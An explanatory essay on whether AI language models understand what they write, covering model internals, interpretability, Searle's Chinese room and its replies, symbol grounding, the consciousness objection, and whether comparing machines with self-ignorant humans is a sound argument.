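# Do AI systems understand, and does it matter that humans do not fully understand themselves?

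## What is being disputed when people ask whether AI understands

Researchers, philosophers and ordinary users disagree about whether AI systems understand what they write. In everyday talk, one person often objects that a chatbot produces the right words but does not truly understand them. Another replies that people do not fully understand themselves either, so it is strange to hold this against a machine. Whether the reply answers the objection depends largely on whether both people are talking about the same kind of understanding.

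Informed people are deeply divided over the objection itself. Of the 480 language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey question, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed, as Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) report in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. The disagreement has continued with newer systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. A month later, the blogger Andy Masley took the other side in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), where he argues that people have a mistaken picture of their own minds and therefore ask the wrong things of machines.

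### What a language model is

The systems at issue are mostly language models, neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they work. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a number. A common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as encoding what the token might mean. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into every vector. The vector for "bat", for example, starts out with traces of both sport and animals, but can lose the animal traces if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last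 layer, the network gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights determine what each layer does to the vectors. They are billions of numbers that fix how strongly one part of the network acts on the next. Training sets them automatically. A program compares the network's prediction with the token that came next in the text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this across enormous quantities of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on human raters' judgements of which outputs they prefer, and, more recently, on problems where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The internal activity, meaning the numbers that flow through the layers as the model processes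 a text, changes from one prompt to the next.

Anyone with access to a model can read all of these numbers, but reading several billion weights explains very little. A traditional program is different because, as Robert Wright points out in Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* (2026), a person can understand the whole thing by reading it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), leading AI companies admit that they do not fully understand their own models, and they have set up whole divisions to interpret them.

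Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network and how that produces its output. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks one thing or property. Researchers look for patterns across many artificial neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one procedure. For example, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a two-step procedure that went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information off the internal activity. One such probe, on the small model Llama-3-8B, classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to the internal activity to see how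 the output changes. For example, a researcher could replace the pattern for Texas with that of another state and check whether the answer changes. Keller and Eisenmann acknowledge that these methods so far explain only a narrow range of capabilities and prompts.

People can agree that an AI system's answers are right and still dispute whether it understands. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as some 17 million lines of computer code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind the proof-checking language Lean had "full confidence" in it. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, which near the end "far outpaced me", according to his statement, described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic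 mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone can accept all of this and still deny that Claude understands number theory.

### A system, a target and a relation between them

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so every claim on the subject has the form "S understands T". They aim to make these claims precise and do not defend any one view of what understanding is.

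Choosing which system to ask about also takes some care. It could be language models as a class, one trained model with its weights frozen, or a trained model with help, such as web access or a person who gives it hints. It could also be the model and the person as a single unit, in which case the understanding need not belong to either of them alone. The choice matters for the Riemann proof, where the system might be Claude by itself, Claude with Lean's checker to correct it, or Claude and Alpöge together.

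Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is time. The formula ignores air friction, so on a certain test EQUATION gets 76% of the items right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. Two scientists can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply, because they hold different accounts of what understanding is.

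On an ability account, to understand something is to be able to do the right things with it, such as use a word appropriately in new contexts, solve problems, make predictions, and answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use. An ability theorist need not side with LOOK-UP just because it scored higher, since the ability that matters is plausibly a general one. When asked about a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION gives a sensible answer, while LOOK-UP has nothing to return.

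Testers observe only a finite number of performances, not a general ability, so they have to guess how far the success extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises this worry about the Riemann proof, noting that models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. An ability theorist can therefore accept that Claude understands a good deal of number theory without accepting that it understands how to plan a wedding.

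On an internal-model account, understanding consists in having the right internal structure. EQUATION contains the way distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains pairs of numbers from which somebody else might work it out. The programs differ in this way even for the cases where they give the same answers. In AI, the right internal structure is usually called a world model, meaning one that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged and changes. This account also fits a common reaction to the Chinese room, John Searle's story of a person who answers Chinese messages from a rule book without knowing any Chinese. However, it is difficult to say which internal structures are good enough and what they have to do. A person whose brain somehow encoded Newton's law of gravitation but who kept misapplying it would be a poor example of someone who understands gravitation, so having a structure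 that goes unused cannot be sufficient. But requiring the internal model to guide behaviour brings in some of the ability account, and Chen and colleagues allow for hybrids of the two.

How much a piece of evidence matters depends on which account of understanding a person holds. An ability theorist takes understanding to be wide and reliable success, so looking inside the network is useful mainly for predicting whether the success will continue. Someone who holds an internal-model account identifies understanding with the structure inside the network and treats a high score as a sign that this structure may be there. Two people can therefore accept the same benchmark results and the same interpretability findings and still disagree about whether the model understands.

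Some people think that neither ability nor structure is enough for understanding without conscious experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. A language model can presumably use the word in all the right sentences, but it has never had the sensation, and on this view understanding "tickle" means connecting the word with a sensation and not just with other words. Chen and colleagues treat experience as a requirement that one can add to either of the other accounts. The requirement is most plausible when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, such as a tickle or grief. Some philosophers extend it beyond experiences. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, and perhaps a being with no experience at all could not gain it.

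On a weaker reading of the same cases, experience may only be how people acquire their internal model of love or of the Sun's size, and another route to the same model would do as well. Masley rejects the requirement for experience for most purposes. He borrows Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. He does not claim that AI has phenomenal consciousness. He thinks that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on forms of access that current models can replicate. Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience, so a critic who bases the objection on it cannot expect a benchmark or a probe to settle the matter.

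Chen and colleagues list one more possible requirement, the right causal history. An image classifier sorts some pictures into "class 949", and one might think that training the system on pictures of strawberries makes this a class of strawberries. Causal history bears more on what a system's words are about than on how well the system handles them.

### Four things one might understand

The opening exchange touches on four different targets of understanding, which are easy to confuse because English uses one verb for all of them. Suppose an electrician arrives at a house after a fire, and a neighbour tells her that the kitchen wiring was faulty. She understands the sentence, in that she knows what it says about the kitchen. She also understands a subject matter, domestic wiring, in that she sees how load, cable thickness and fuses depend on one another. She understands why something is so,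 in this case that the house caught fire because a loose joint heated up and set light to the insulation. And she may or may not understand herself, which means knowing how her own thoughts, answers and choices come about. For example, if she walked straight to the right socket, she may or may not be able to tell what made her look there first.

In ordinary life, people can know why something happened without understanding why. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the fire example. A child can learn from an adult that faulty wiring caused the fire, and so know why it happened, without any grasp of how faulty wiring causes a fire. On Wei's analysis, everyday understanding-why requires two explanations, one of the fact and another of why the first explains it, and the child has only the first. Something similar can happen to professional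 mathematicians. People who trust the Lean checkers have excellent grounds to believe the Riemann Hypothesis, yet in an AFP report published by Gulf News as *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Alpöge himself said that he had not yet mastered all of the mathematics in the proof.

Understanding also comes in degrees. A child who explains the Earth's orbit by saying that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding it in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. Wei observes that the child knows just as much in the seminar, but the standard is higher. Wei's logic has increasingly strict standards, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines ideal understanding as meeting all of them. If "fully" understanding something means understanding it in this ideal sense, then people do not fully understand themselves, but they do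 not fully understand wiring or the solar system either, and nobody would conclude that electricians fail to understand wiring. The critic's word was "truly", which concerns whether the machine has real understanding to any degree.

The larger mistake in the exchange is a change of target. The critic doubts that the chatbot understands what its words mean, the medicine it gives advice about, or the reasons it offers. The reply is about whether people understand themselves. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the reply changes the system from a machine to a person, as one expects of a comparison, but it also changes the target. To keep the same target, the second speaker would have to say that people do not understand sentences, wiring or the causes of fires either, and hardly anyone wants to say that.

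"Ourselves" has two readings, too. It can mean that a person does not know how her own thoughts come about, or that science does not know how the brain works. These readings differ in both who lacks understanding and what is not understood. A well-known use of the reply that humans do not understand themselves either is about the brain. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024) describes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive was asked whether his company should keep releasing models whose workings it does not understand. He answered that nobody understands the listener's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, and that one can still ask a person to explain why he thinks something. The question was whether people understand GPT, not whether GPT itself understands.

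Wei notes that someone who asks why a person knows that the Earth orbits the Sun is normally asking for that person's evidence, and that explaining the orbit would not answer the question. An astronomer could understand the orbit very well and only vaguely remember where she first got the belief. Some views connect understanding the world more closely with understanding oneself. Mitchell and Krakauer, for instance, describe humanlike understanding as resting on mental models of outside things and also of one's own internal state and "self". But people who reply that humans do not fully understand themselves either usually assume, without arguing for it, that anyone who lacks self-understanding to some degree lacks understanding of everything else to the same degree.

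## Why correct answers are said not to show understanding

When a person answers questions about a story correctly, people normally take this as evidence that she understood it. Critics of AI have to explain why the same answers should count for less when they come from a machine. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never be enough for understanding, however good the answers are. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and the linguist Emily Bender have argued that a system that has only words cannot connect them to the things they stand for. Others, including the physicist Roger Penrose and Searle himself in later work, hold that understanding requires consciousness. These arguments have different premises, so a good reply to one can fail to answer the others, though people often treat them as the same argument.

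### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories, including things the stories left out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most readers will say that he did not eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer because its designers had given it a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

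*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) separates two claims about such programs. "Weak AI", to which Searle did not object, is the claim that they are useful tools for studying the mind. "Strong AI" is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories, and that its program explains how people understand them.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another only by shape. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.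 The same people also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
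2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument, which is meant to explain why the man in the room fails:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, as the rule book does.
2. Minds have content. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form is not the same thing as content and is not enough to produce it.
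4. Therefore a program by itself is not enough for a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and the Chinese room is Searle's evidence for it.

Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded human brains as machines. He also allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. His later article *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) separates the question of whether a machine can think from the question of whether anything could think just by running a program. His argument concerns only the second question. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he put the computer's understanding of its stories at zero.

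The argument applies to language models too, although they work very differently from Schank's program. A model runs by doing arithmetic with its weights, and a person could in principle do the same arithmetic with a pencil. But even a small model like Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights, and each token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. At one multiplication a second, the person would need about 250 years to produce a single token.

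Some critics think that numbers like this make Searle's intuition unreliable. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared him to someone who waves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The waving does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Perhaps the man in the room is likewise too slow for anyone to recognise his understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubts that speed matters this much. He argues that if humans met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, the humans would not conclude that they themselves had never understood human languages.

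### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. He plays the role of a computer's central processor, and nobody thinks the processor understands Chinese. On this view, Searle has shown that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but strong AI's claim was about the whole system.

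Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know that a certain squiggle means "hamburger". Searle concluded that the system could not understand Chinese either, because it was just a part of him.

This does not follow, because a part of a person can do things that the whole person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the catcher's brain may solve tensor equations, though he could not solve one himself. The AI pioneer John McCarthy made a similar point about the memorising man in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but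 McCarthy held that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

The philosopher David Cole makes this easier to accept with an example. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not be about Searle's height, home or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them, so if anyone is answering, it is someone other than Searle. Cole also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The two sets of answers express different memories, and the Chinese speaker denies knowing any Korean. One physical system would then seem to support two speakers, neither of whom is Searle or the whole system. Philosophers call this version the virtual mind reply.

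Searle had considered a similar objection, that the memorising man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He thought the two were not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it had the right inputs and outputs and a program in between, and whether these are enough was the question at issue. He added that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks that it understands anything. He found it absurd that a man who does not understand Chinese could come to understand it in conjunction with some bits of paper. Critics who wrote to The New York Review of Books took this remark as a sign that he had misunderstood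 the reply.

Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. However, he was trying to prove that no system could understand just by running a program. The man's ignorance does not prove this, because the man would be just as ignorant if the systems reply were correct.

### The robot reply

Other critics agree that the room does not understand Chinese and think it lacks contact with the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one, or because someone has explained it in terms of other things they have seen. So these critics propose, in what is called the robot reply, to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, and let it learn the word "hamburger" roughly as a child would.

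Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that understanding is more than symbol manipulation, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, so the camera's output is just more squiggles to him, and processing them doesn't add to his understanding.

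This answer has the same weakness as the answer to the systems reply. The man inside the robot does not know what its camera shows, but this does not prove that the robot doesn't know. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the example tested the wrong causal connection. A symbol connected to the world only through a little man in the robot's head may not be about anything, but this does not show that every causal connection would fail to give it meaning. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was.

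Searle's argument that the robot reply concedes his point is harder to answer. If the symbols get their content from cameras, arms and a history of dealings with hamburgers, then the program by itself was not enough, and that was all he set out to show. A defender of the robot reply can therefore reject strong AI in Searle's sense and still believe that some computers understand, because real computers are never just programs.

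David Chalmers makes a related point with a parody of Searle's argument. Recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is absurd because following a recipe can produce something crumbly even though the recipe itself is not. Similarly, a program on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a complicated physical object with causes and effects. Searle had an answer to this in 1980. A recipe specifies ingredients such as flour and butter, whereas a program does not specify any particular material. The man could run it with water pipes and valves, and Searle thought it obvious that pipes do not understand Chinese. This answer relies on the intuition that plumbing cannot understand, and no longer on his own failure to learn Chinese. The intuition is similar to the one in Leibniz's much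 older story of a thinking machine as large as a mill.

I grant the critic that excellent answers do not by themselves prove understanding, since we can at least describe a case where a person gives good answers without understanding any of them.

### Form without meaning

The second argument concerns how words become connected to things, which Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown symbols with other unknown symbols, so the learner could look up words forever without finding out what any of them means. An English-speaking adult might eventually decipher the dictionary, but only because she already has a language whose words she can connect to things.

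Harnad's solution was to ground some words outside language. A system that can pick out horses and stripes with its senses can attach "horse" and "stripes" to them directly. It can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one. A fairly small set of grounded words can support a large vocabulary, but on Harnad's view some words have to be grounded.

In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied the same concern to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. By form they meant anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By meaning they meant the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually something outside language. Their argument runs roughly like this:

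1. To learn meaning is to learn how forms relate to something outside language.
2. A model that trains only on text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone do not reveal what they relate to.
4. Therefore such a model cannot learn meaning from its training.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates the argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. It notices that certain words turn up in similar places. But if it were shown a coconut and a rope, it could not tell which one the word "coconut" referred to.

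One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus cannot build anything from the instructions, but it can send the sort of praise B used to send, and A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus now fails, because a useful answer requires knowing what bears and sticks are and what one can do with them.

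In this last scene, Bender and Koller make a prediction about behaviour that has not held up well for language models. A current chatbot asked how to fend off a bear with two sticks will generally give sensible advice. They can fairly reply that people have written a great deal about bears, so a model can draw on text of a kind that never went through the cable. But if enough text can make up for never having met a bear, a good answer no longer shows whether the system knows what bears are, and a critic has to defend the third premise on other grounds.

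Bender and three co-authors gave the argument its best-known slogan in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that combine pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. She did not soften her position as the models improved. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, still describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

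One reply is that meaning does not always lie outside language. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued that much of a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, or how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. This is plausible for many words. People understand "unicorn" without ever having seen one, and "although" without being able to point at anything it refers to. On this view, knowing that a model was trained on text does not settle whether it grasps meanings. One would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

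The computer scientist Christopher Manning uses the word "shehnai" to argue that language models learn meanings. Someone who has held a shehnai has some idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one played has a richer idea. But a person who has only been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also has part of the meaning, because she can connect the word to India, reeds and music. Language models learn an enormous number of such connections.

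Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, replies that the person can learn from the description only because she already understands "oboe" and "Indian". He distinguishes co-text, the words around a word, from context, which also includes the situation, the speakers and the world they live in. People can learn new words from co-text because they already understand some context, as even babies do before they can speak. Durt argues that a language model has only co-text. He does not think it merely parrots, because its training text came from people who used words in real situations, and patterns in that text can make up for a remarkable amount of missing context.

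Durt's reply works against anyone who argues directly from people to models, as Manning does, but it does not rule out that a large enough web of connections could have content of its own. The deeper problem for conceptual role is that one web of relations can fit more than one subject. The same equations describe a simple electrical circuit and water flowing through pipes, so a learner who had only the equations could not tell whether they were about current or water. More connections narrow the possibilities, but it is unclear whether they could ever leave only one.

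Another reply is that words do need a connection to the world, but the words in a model's training text already have one. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen draw on a tradition in which reference depends on a word's history, not on what the speaker has in mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who helped found this tradition, could not tell an elm from a beech. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", because he had picked up the word from a community in which some people could tell them apart. Language models train on text with such a history. People wrote "elm" about elms, and a model that carries on their use of the word may also refer to elms, even though it has never encountered a tree.

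It is disputable whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other people did, and it is not obvious that a model intends anything. Even if the reply succeeds, it may not show that the model understands, because words can refer without the speaker understanding much about what they refer to. A schoolchild who overhears the words "Riemann Hypothesis" can ask what the Riemann Hypothesis is, and her question is about the right conjecture although she understands nothing of it.

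The second premise has also become less accurate since 2020. Many current systems train on images as well as text, and some can act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. Durt would count a video file as more co-text, because the model receives it as numbers, and Searle said much the same about the robot's camera. But this objection no longer depends on the system having trained only on text. Critics who make it need to explain why nerve impulses from an eye can connect a person to the world if numbers from a camera can never connect a system to it.

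### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Penrose holds that understanding, in the ordinary use of the word, requires some awareness. He adds that intelligence requires understanding, so that on his view nothing is intelligent unless it is conscious. Applied to AI, the argument is short:

1. Nothing understands unless it is conscious.
2. AI systems are not conscious.
3. Therefore AI systems do not understand.

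By 2010 Searle was also describing the Chinese room as showing that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument does not directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness. One might think that a program could produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Harnad reached a similar position from the grounding problem, arguing in 2012 that even a robot with properly grounded symbols would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

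Critics of the first premise point out that much human understanding happens without awareness. Someone who reads that a bat flew out of a cave takes "bat" to mean the animal, usually without noticing that she has ruled out the sports equipment. The philosopher Larry Hauser uses the possibility of unconscious understanding against the Chinese room. Searle concludes that he understands no Chinese because this seems obvious to him. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but Hauser thinks the man in the room could be an exception. This is hard to believe of a man who cannot say which symbol means "hamburger", but Hauser's objection does show that Searle relies on introspection at a crucial step.

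*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) offers a more general reply, which distinguishes meaning from conscious access to meaning. Its example is the mathematical notion of a group. When mathematicians such as Évariste Galois introduced the notion, groups had many properties that nobody had yet thought of, so its meaning went beyond what anyone was aware of. This is a good reason to think that meaning does not depend on awareness at every moment, but a weaker reason to think the same of understanding, because nobody understood those properties before anyone had thought of them.

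The examples from ordinary life are similarly limited. They refute the claim that awareness must accompany every act of understanding, but not Searle's later, more careful claim that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On that view, people can understand many things without being aware of them at the time, but a being that was never aware of anything would understand nothing. The person reading about the bat is conscious and could say, if asked, which kind of bat she had in mind.

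A different thought experiment challenges it further. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Everything else in you worked as it should to produce the correct answer. You will go on to use the 12 correctly, and nobody who taught you arithmetic ever checked your experiences, even though it might seem that you misunderstood the question. If experience and use can differ in this way, we have to decide which of them to judge understanding by, and in teaching and testing people we have always judged it by use.

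The second premise also needs support, which is hard to find while nobody can measure experience.

### What each objection says is missing

The three arguments differ on what AI systems lack. Searle says they lack content, because manipulating symbols by shape never makes the symbols about anything. Harnad, Bender and Koller say they lack a connection to the world, but leave open that a system with the right senses or training could have one. Penrose and the later Searle say they lack experience. A robot that learned its words by handling things might satisfy Bender and Koller, but Searle would imagine himself inside it, manipulating symbols without understanding them, and Penrose would ask whether it was aware.

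Many people who say that chatbots do not really understand object that the answers come from the wrong kind of process, such as memorised examples or superficial correlations, whereas a person would work the answer out. Ned Block's imaginary Blockhead, a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, is the extreme case. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding involves building compressed models of causes and effects, as Newton did when he explained the motions of the planets by gravity. They say these models let people learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar situations.

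Some of Searle's critics agree that the room doesn't understand, but only because of how its program works. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but he blames its rigid, rule-based design and thinks a neural network could do better. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say the room fails because its rule book, unlike a language model, contains no model of what the language means. Searle explicitly rejected this reading of his argument. He held that no formal process is sufficient for understanding, so a better program could not have changed his mind.

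This complaint is the most open to experiment of the four. Researchers cannot test for experience, and no result about a particular program bears on Searle's claim about all programs. Whether a word refers through its history depends largely on facts outside the network. But a system that relies on a superficial cue should fail when researchers remove it. Mitchell and Krakauer report a case in which the language model BERT nearly matched human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers found that the presence of words such as "not" helped predict the correct answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

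An experiment like this can show that a system used a cue unrelated to the subject, but not how general or compressed a process must be to count as understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to talk about shortcuts if an immense system of correlations could do everything that human understanding does.

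## What the comparison with humans can prove

People accused of a fault often answer that the accuser has it too. This reply is called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. If a doctor who smokes tells a patient to quit, the patient can point out that the doctor smokes too, but the doctor's habit has no bearing on what cigarettes do to the patient's lungs. Likewise, if chatbots do not understand what they write, finding that people are confused too does not change that.

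Some replies of this kind are good, though. Suppose a landlord turns a tenant away because she has a dog, and she points out that the man upstairs has two. Her reply doesn't show that dogs do no damage, but the landlord can no longer refuse her just for having a dog unless he also turns out the man upstairs or finds a relevant difference between them, such as a larger deposit. This is a parity argument, an argument that the same standard must apply to two cases unless somebody shows a relevant difference.

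The tenant's reply works because the landlord relied on a general rule and exempted someone from it, whereas the doctor's advice involved no such rule. The reply about AI is more like the tenant's when a critic claims that nothing understands unless it can explain how it reached its answers, because people who cannot explain this are a problem for that rule. If the critic claims instead that a particular chatbot memorised its answers, the reply is more like the patient's, since the critic has stated no rule that people break.

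### Companions in guilt

Moral philosophers have worked out the sound form of the argument in some detail. In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that there are no moral facts. If there were any, he thought, they would give people reasons to act whatever those people happened to want, and it would be very strange for anything in the universe to do that. He advised defenders of morality to look for "companions in guilt", meaning other things that have the same strange feature and that nobody wants to give up. Terence Cuneo and others later proposed reasons for belief. Someone who has seen the evidence that smoking causes cancer has a reason to believe it, even if she would much rather not. The argument then goes:

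1. If this strange feature rules out moral facts, it also rules out reasons for belief.
2. There are reasons for belief.
3. Therefore the feature does not rule out moral facts.

This removes one argument against moral facts, but there could be others. Some opponents say that reasons for belief differ from moral facts because they are only facts about what the evidence supports. Bart Streumer accepts the parity and denies that there are reasons for belief either.

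The reply about AI has the same structure:

1. If a machine fails to understand because it cannot explain how it reaches its answers, then people who cannot explain this fail to understand too.
2. People do understand.
3. Therefore the inability does not show that the machine fails to understand.

The second premise is hard to doubt, partly because we all learned the word "understand" from cases of people understanding things. But someone who accepts the parity between people and machines still has three options. She can keep the critic's standard and conclude that neither people nor machines understand. She can give up the standard, which leaves open whether the machine understands. Or she can conclude that both understand, but then she needs a positive reason to think the machine does, and the argument above contains none.

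In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2022) comes close to giving up the standard. He thinks it is unclear how anyone would tell "real understanding" from "fake understanding", and proposes retiring the idea of fake understanding until someone can. He also describes a "you too" reply from LaMDA, Google's chatbot at the time. He asked it whether it was a philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. It answered that it was conscious, and when he asked how he would know, it replied that he could not prove he wasn't a zombie either. As he says, the exchange proves nothing. If he cannot prove that he is conscious, that doesn't support LaMDA's claim that it is.

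### Four versions of the reply

People who compare machines with humans in this way rely on at least four different premises:

- **People judge one another by behaviour too.** A manager decides that a colleague understands a contract from what the colleague says and does about it, so the same performance should count for a machine.
- **People cannot say how they understand.** They recognise a face or follow a sentence without knowing how they do it.
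- **People's own grasp is partial.** Popescu-Belis (2026) gives a typical example in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, asking whether the errors and hallucinations of language models are not frequent in human productions too.
- **Inside people there is only mechanism as well.** Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) imagines an AI enthusiast who hears that a chatbot is only electric charges moving around, and answers that particles moving around are "all you are too!"

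The replies from self-ignorance, partial grasp and mechanism each rest on a supposed defect that people share with machines. If they succeed, they remove an objection but give no reason to think that the machine understands. The reply from behaviour could prove more, because it rests on the claim that machines also have something people already accept as good evidence of understanding. If there is no relevant difference between people and machines, it supports granting understanding to both.

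### Turing's plea for fair play

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, gave the reply from behaviour its best-known form. He had already asked for "fair play" for machines in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which Estrada (2017) quotes in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*. He was answering the objection that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, while a mathematician can always look for new methods. Turing replied that mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and that people forgive them and give them another chance but would probably show a machine no mercy. He said that a machine that has to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems behind the objection do not limit the intelligence of a machine that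 is allowed to make mistakes.

Turing made a similar point about originality. A mathematician goes through long training, which he compared to putting instruction tables into a machine, and even then no one person adds very much to human knowledge. He saw no reason to expect more of a machine.

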